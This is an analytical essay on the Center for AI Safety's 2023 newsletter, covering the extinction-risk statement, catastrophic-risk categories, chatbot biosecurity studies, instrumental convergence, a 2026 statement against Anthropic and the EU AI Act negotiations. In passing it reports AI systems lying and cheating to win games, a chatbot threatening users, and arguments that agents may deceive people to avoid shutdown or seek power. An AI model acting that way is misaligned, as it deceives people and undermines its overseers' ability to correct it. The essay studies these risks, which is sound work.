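Emily Bender, who had also criticised the pause letter, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer made a similar complaint, citing propaganda and bias, and feared a "moral panic" that would lead to bad policy.

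Others suspected the companies' motives. Meyer thought the wording suited executives because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that talk of an apocalypse "serves your marketing strategy". It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation too, and got a say when the laws were written. The suspicion was already familiar, as the headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* shows.

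It is reasonable to suspect the company heads of self-interest, since they could sign without changing anything they did, though a self-interested warning could still be correct. Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for why Hinton signed, because he had given up a job at Google, or why professors with no AI company to promote did.

The statement attracted so many signers because it proposed no policy. Hendrycks hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". But the signers had not agreed to any particular measure, so their names cannot count as support for the licensing that CAIS endorsed four weeks later.

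CAIS replied to the complaint about present harms on 5 June with a one-page post, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It argued that researchers who study fairness and those who study safety want many of the same laws, and gave three examples:

1. Developers of general-purpose AI should be legally liable for harm, with no standard disclaimer that shifts the responsibility to their customers.
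2. Regulators should examine such systems throughout their development, including the data used to train them.
3. A person should be able to step in and override an automated decision that may cause harm.

The first two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. In issue 9, CAIS repeated the points about liability and human override, saying liability could cover everything from copyright infringement to chemical weapons. It also credited the AI Now Institute with a phrase about overriding decisions, which it had quoted from the EU's proposed AI Act in the post a day earlier.

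The overlap is real but uneven. A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to test its products more carefully, whatever the harm is. But no company can pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so liability is weakest against the risk in the statement. Human override works when a person can see that a decision is wrong, as with a biased refusal of a loan, but it would do less against an agent that deceives people to avoid being switched off. CAIS also hoped that oversight of training data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research", which someone concerned about bias or copyright might not want. The post shows that the two groups could support some of the same bills, but it does not settle what to regulate first.

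### Four sources of catastrophe

In issue 11, the Center for AI Safety gave its fullest explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe, presenting its own paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper groups the dangers by their source.

| Source | How it could lead to catastrophe | Example in issue 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to build a weapon or spread propaganda | ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity |
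| Racing | Companies and armed forces neglect safety to stay ahead of rivals | An AI pilot that won five out of five simulated dogfights against an Air Force pilot |
| Careless organisations | Small failures go uncorrected until a large one follows | Facebook's former motto, "Move fast and break things" |
| Loss of control | An agent pursues a badly chosen goal, or a good goal by dangerous means | AI systems that learned to lie in order to win games |

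Some of the remedies had appeared in the post of 5 June, such as legal liability and human control of critical decisions. Others concerned how developers run their companies. CAIS wanted developers to copy airports and nuclear power plants, where staff treat a small problem as a sign of a deeper one. It also wanted them to have internal auditors who report directly to the board, and several layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another lets through. CAIS also warned against "safetywashing", in which a developer improves its image on safety without doing much to reduce the risks.

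Most of the examples show that people are careless or malicious, which few readers would have doubted. CAIS acknowledged that neither ChaosGPT nor ChatGPT's answers about pathogens had yet caused any harm. Its evidence that companies were racing to develop AI was better, but mainly concerned Microsoft. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had announced that "the race starts today", and within weeks the company's chatbot was threatening users. Another executive then wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. CAIS concluded from this that AI developers in general were "skimping on safety". Such failures could lead to a catastrophe only if future systems were much more capable, and CAIS relied on arguments in the other June issues to support that premise.

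### Chatbots and biological weapons

The most concrete evidence of malicious use was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had reported a week earlier in *AI Safety Newsletter #10*. Students spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might start a pandemic. The chatbots suggested several pathogens and gave some guidance on how to obtain them. CAIS wrote that language models could already give non-experts "detailed instructions", but that, according to the researchers, no current model could provide the full set. In issue 11, CAIS repeated the first claim but left out the limitation.

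The exercise had no comparison group of similar students with only a search engine and textbooks. It therefore could not show whether chatbots add to the danger, because there was no way to tell how much of the information was already easy to find.

CAIS accepted this criticism as "fair" in *AI Safety Newsletter #33*, in April 2024. It explained that what matters is marginal risk, the danger that would not exist without the AI system. By then OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, had each asked people to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Neither study found that the models significantly improved the plans. CAIS pointed out that some of the models had been trained to refuse such questions, so the results might understate what a model without safeguards could do. Some critics also thought OpenAI had set its threshold for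 a significant result too high. CAIS concluded that the chatbots of the time were "not clearly a biosecurity threat", though later ones might be.

The correction was candid, but it applied only to the models of that time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make such weapons.

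### How close AI was to the human brain

In issue 9, CAIS used a report by the research group Epoch AI to discuss when AI might reach human level. One argument compares the size of AI models with that of the brain. CAIS wrote that the most advanced models had "hundreds of millions" of parameters, adjustable numbers that work like the connections between neurons, and that the brain had about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 1,000 times as many. A thousandth of 100 trillion is 100 billion, so CAIS must have meant hundreds of billions. If models had only hundreds of millions of parameters, the brain would be several hundred thousand times larger, and the comparison would suggest that AI was still very far behind.

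The figures in the second comparison are consistent. If the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in 30 years, which is nearly a billion seconds, and Google used about that many operations to train its language model PaLM. CAIS said that passing these thresholds would not guarantee any new ability. It was right to be cautious, because a synapse and a parameter are only loosely alike and nobody knew how much computation human-level thought requires.

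### Would AI systems seek power?

Bengio's claim that almost any goal gives an AI agent a reason to stay switched on is part of a broader thesis, called instrumental convergence, that almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to gain power. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presented the thesis without objections in issues 8 and 11, then questioned it in issue 12, which summarised a draft of CAIS's own paper. In the draft, CAIS accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that pursuing it takes time and effort and may fail, and that developers might give an agent an aversion to power. It adds that few people spend their lives trying to become immortal or all-powerful, though most could achieve more if they were. According to CAIS, the paper shows mathematically that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, there is "no reason to think" it will seek power or protect itself.

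CAIS did not give the paper's title, but the description fits *Instrumental Divergence* by J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who held a fellowship at CAIS in 2023. The journal *Philosophical Studies* later published the paper, and the published conclusion is less sweeping. Gallow finds that even agents with random desires tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. But Gallow finds no such tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

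Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes at random. One door leads to a choice between two of them, and another door leads only to the third. The agent's favourite is behind the first door two times out of three. Power often consists of having more options, so "no reason" was too strong, but a slight preference for open options is very different from trying to take over the world.

CAIS drew cautious conclusions from the draft, noting that developers do not choose goals at random and that agents trained to score well in text-based games had often lied and cheated. It also relied on Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. Still, this was the first time in the twelve issues that CAIS gave readers a sustained argument against a standard reason for fearing AI.

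### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released another one-paragraph statement with famous signers, this time criticizing Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first", of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS supported the charges by pointing out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and by accusing it of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

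CAIS described its role in two ways. Its press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) said CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signers. The second description is more informative, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

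The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists the Anthropic leaders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah as signatories of the 2023 statement. Tribe, McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, signed both statements. In 2023 CAIS had presented Dario Amodei's signature as a sign of how seriously the field took the danger, while critics said that such warnings also served the companies. CAIS's charge against Anthropic in 2026 resembles that criticism, as well as what CAIS had called safetywashing in issue 11. Amodei may have been sincere on both occasions. In issue 3 CAIS had attributed Anthropic's haste to competitive pressure, but in 2026 it blamed the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

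## The EU AI Act negotiations as the newsletter reported them

While American senators were still asking whether to regulate AI, the European Union had already been working on a law for two years. CAIS gave the EU AI Act much less space than it gave the Senate hearing or its own statement. It explained the main dispute in two paragraphs of issue 3, and its later coverage was mostly single sentences and links.

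### A law based on uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, unanimously adopted its own version on 6 December 2022, and the elected Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The three institutions then had to agree on a single text, so writing about "the Act" that spring referred to one of several drafts.

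All the drafts tied a company's duties mainly to what its system was for. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) gives social scoring as an example of a use the Act would ban. High-risk systems were the next tier below the banned uses. In issue 3, the Center for AI Safety said there were eight high-risk "applications", including hiring, biometrics and criminal justice. (The eight are actually broad areas, each with its own list of uses.) Makers of high-risk systems would need suitable training data, technical documentation and records of how the system ran. They would also have to provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

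This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because the company selling it knows it is for hiring. But ChatGPT can rank applicants, write a poem or translate a letter, and OpenAI did not choose one of these as its purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared the attempt to cover such systems to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". CAIS made the same point more mildly, writing that general-purpose AI raised doubts about regulating only "a handful of specific applications".

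### The experts' letter

The open letter that CAIS described in issue 3 was a policy brief by Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, including Hendrycks. Timnit Gebru had criticised the pause letter weeks earlier, so the brief is an early example of the cooperation between fairness and safety researchers that CAIS called for in June.

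According to the brief, the Commission's draft effectively exempted the original developer of a general-purpose system unless the developer itself adapted the system for a high-risk use. The Council's draft gave original developers some duties but left the details for later. It exempted any developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse.

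Gebru and colleagues had two main objections. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't correct the faults that data causes. Some harms, such as hate speech or the release of private phone numbers and medical documents the model has memorised, can also arise whatever the model is used for. They concluded that developers should be responsible for their data and design choices, and should not be able to shift that responsibility to customers with a standard disclaimer. But they warned against writing specific tests into the law, since researchers did not agree on how to evaluate these systems and a fixed test could become a "checkbox exercise".

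CAIS summarised the brief as asking for developers to be "liable for harm caused by their systems", which goes further than the brief does. Gebru and colleagues objected to passing liability on to customers, but they mainly asked for careful checking before release and did not propose a rule about who should pay damages. CAIS repeated the stronger version in issue 9.

The brief also called for a very broad definition of general-purpose AI that would include image recognition and even statistical models that hospitals or welfare offices could adapt. That would have placed duties on many developers whose systems were nothing like ChatGPT. Parliament chose a narrower category, the foundation model. According to Inside Privacy, Parliament defined this as a model "trained on broad data at scale" that is general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

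### From the committee vote to issue 7

Two parliamentary committees approved this approach on 11 May. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* led with the vote on 31 May, explaining why general-purpose systems mattered and which votes and negotiations would come next (Jones, 2023). Issue 8 of the *AI Safety Newsletter*, published on 30 May, did not cover the EU. The policy story in issue 10, published on 13 June, the day before the full Parliament voted, covered the United States and Britain.

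The Center for AI Safety mentioned the committees' decision in issue 7, as part of the argument for an American agency. It wrote that European lawmakers had "rejected" domain-specific regulation of general-purpose systems and had proposed to bring those systems under the Act. The lawmakers had proposed that, but "rejected" was too strong, because they had kept the list of high-risk uses and added a second set of duties for foundation models.

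The European example was a good precedent for regulating general-purpose models directly, but it gave little support to CAIS's proposal for an agency that would review and license models before release. Under Parliament's text, developers were responsible for making sure their own models met the rules. Parliament noted that methods for outside audits were still under development, and it assigned a new AI Office to monitor how well the rules for foundation models worked.

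### OpenAI's lobbying and the status of GPT-4

The full Parliament approved its text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported. The Center for AI Safety covered the vote in one item of its links list in issue 11, on 22 June. It added that OpenAI was lobbying for less regulation and claiming that ChatGPT should not count as high-risk. Five days later, in issue 12, the center wrote that OpenAI had made this argument about GPT-4 and that "regulators assented", so "key governance requirements" would not apply to the model under the current draft.

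Perrigo (2023) made the lobbying public on 20 June in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which described documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. The most important was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT and six months before GPT-4, so the paper discusses neither. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could put it to high-risk uses, and made similar arguments about its image generator, DALL·E. The same reasoning would apply to GPT-4, since OpenAI feared that the law would capture all its general-purpose systems, but CAIS gave readers the impression that OpenAI had made the claim about that much more capable model.

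One of several changes OpenAI wanted concerned the Council's exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses. A developer would lose this exemption if it had reason to expect misuse, and OpenAI pointed out that this could encourage companies to "turn a blind eye". It proposed exempting developers that forbid high-risk uses, regularly check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it. OpenAI was right about the incentive, but its solution would have kept the kind of disclaimer that Gebru and colleagues opposed, and would have given developers a large say in whether their precautions were reasonable.

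OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they wrote text that people could mistake for human writing. It asked for permission to make safety updates without a new official assessment, and for lighter treatment of minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description.

Parliament dropped the amendment on human-like text, and lawmakers added an exemption for minor uses close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who had signed the experts' brief, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had changed a great deal since. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI itself achieved, because Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest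 duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses.

CAIS was therefore right that Parliament did not treat GPT-4 as high-risk in itself. The European Parliament wrote that its new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". But those duties, in Article 28b of the text, would have applied to GPT-4 anyway, and CAIS did not mention them. Before releasing any foundation model, a developer would have to:

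1. identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document the risks that remained;
2. check its data sources for bias and suitability;
3. test the model extensively and bring its predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity to an appropriate level;
4. measure its energy use and, once official standards existed, reduce it;
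5. write the documentation that customers needed to comply with the law, and keep it available for ten years;
6. set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images or video would also have to safeguard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The draft would not exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses.

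These duties overlap heavily with those for high-risk systems, though Article 28b does not include the detailed rules on human oversight. A company that built GPT-4 into a hiring tool would have had the full high-risk duties, and OpenAI would have had to give that company the information and technical help needed to comply. So CAIS was right that some important requirements would not apply to GPT-4 directly, but readers could easily have concluded that the law would barely regulate it.

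The omission is surprising because the text took up some of CAIS's concerns, including corrigibility, the AI safety research term for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility was also the subject of Bengio's warning in issue 6. In the main part of issue 12, CAIS wrote that "many parliamentarians" were calling for policies on general-purpose AI, almost two weeks after Parliament voted for such a policy.

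### The Stanford scores

In issue 12, CAIS also linked to a study of leading models, including GPT-4, and reported that they "often do not comply with the EU AI Act's requirements". This was hard to reconcile with the issue's item about OpenAI, from which readers would have learned that key requirements did not apply to GPT-4. CAIS did not explain that the two items referred to different sets of rules.

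Stanford University researchers published the study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the day after the vote. They found 22 requirements for foundation model developers in Parliament's text and chose the 12 that they could judge from public information. They scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum total of 48. Two of the researchers scored every developer independently, and the whole team settled the differences. The two scorers' agreement was substantial, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Tech Brew (2023) reported the totals for four of the models.

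| Developer | Model | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and BigScience | Bloom | 36 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 |
| AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic | One model each | Below 12 |

Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk reduction and testing. None of them explained which risks they had been unable to reduce, although the draft required this. Developers that published their models tended to be open about data and computing power, and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, got 19 of the 20 points for these. Companies that kept their models closed did better on requirements about deployment, where Google got 11 of 12 points.

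The scores mostly measure what developers disclosed, so they are weak evidence about which models were dangerous. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, yet Anthropic was in the lowest group. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, told Axios that because of the missing information "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". Bommasani and colleagues wrote the scoring rules themselves and warned that they were not offering a legal interpretation. They had to leave out some of the most demanding requirements, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest.

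The scores did show that the 12 requirements were within reach. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have had 42 points. This was evidence against the fear that the law would drive companies away. In May, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

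### What became law

The EU institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final version refers to "general-purpose AI models" and divides the duties differently from Parliament's text. All developers of these models must meet rules on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is based on computing power, like the one Altman had described to the Senate.

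The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* explains that the company now publishes summaries of its training content to comply with them. The Center for AI Safety was paying more attention to the Act by then, and in July 2025 it led issue 59 of the newsletter with the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

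The rules for high-risk systems, which were the core of the original proposal, are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. General-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft had largely exempted, came under enforceable rules before hiring software did.
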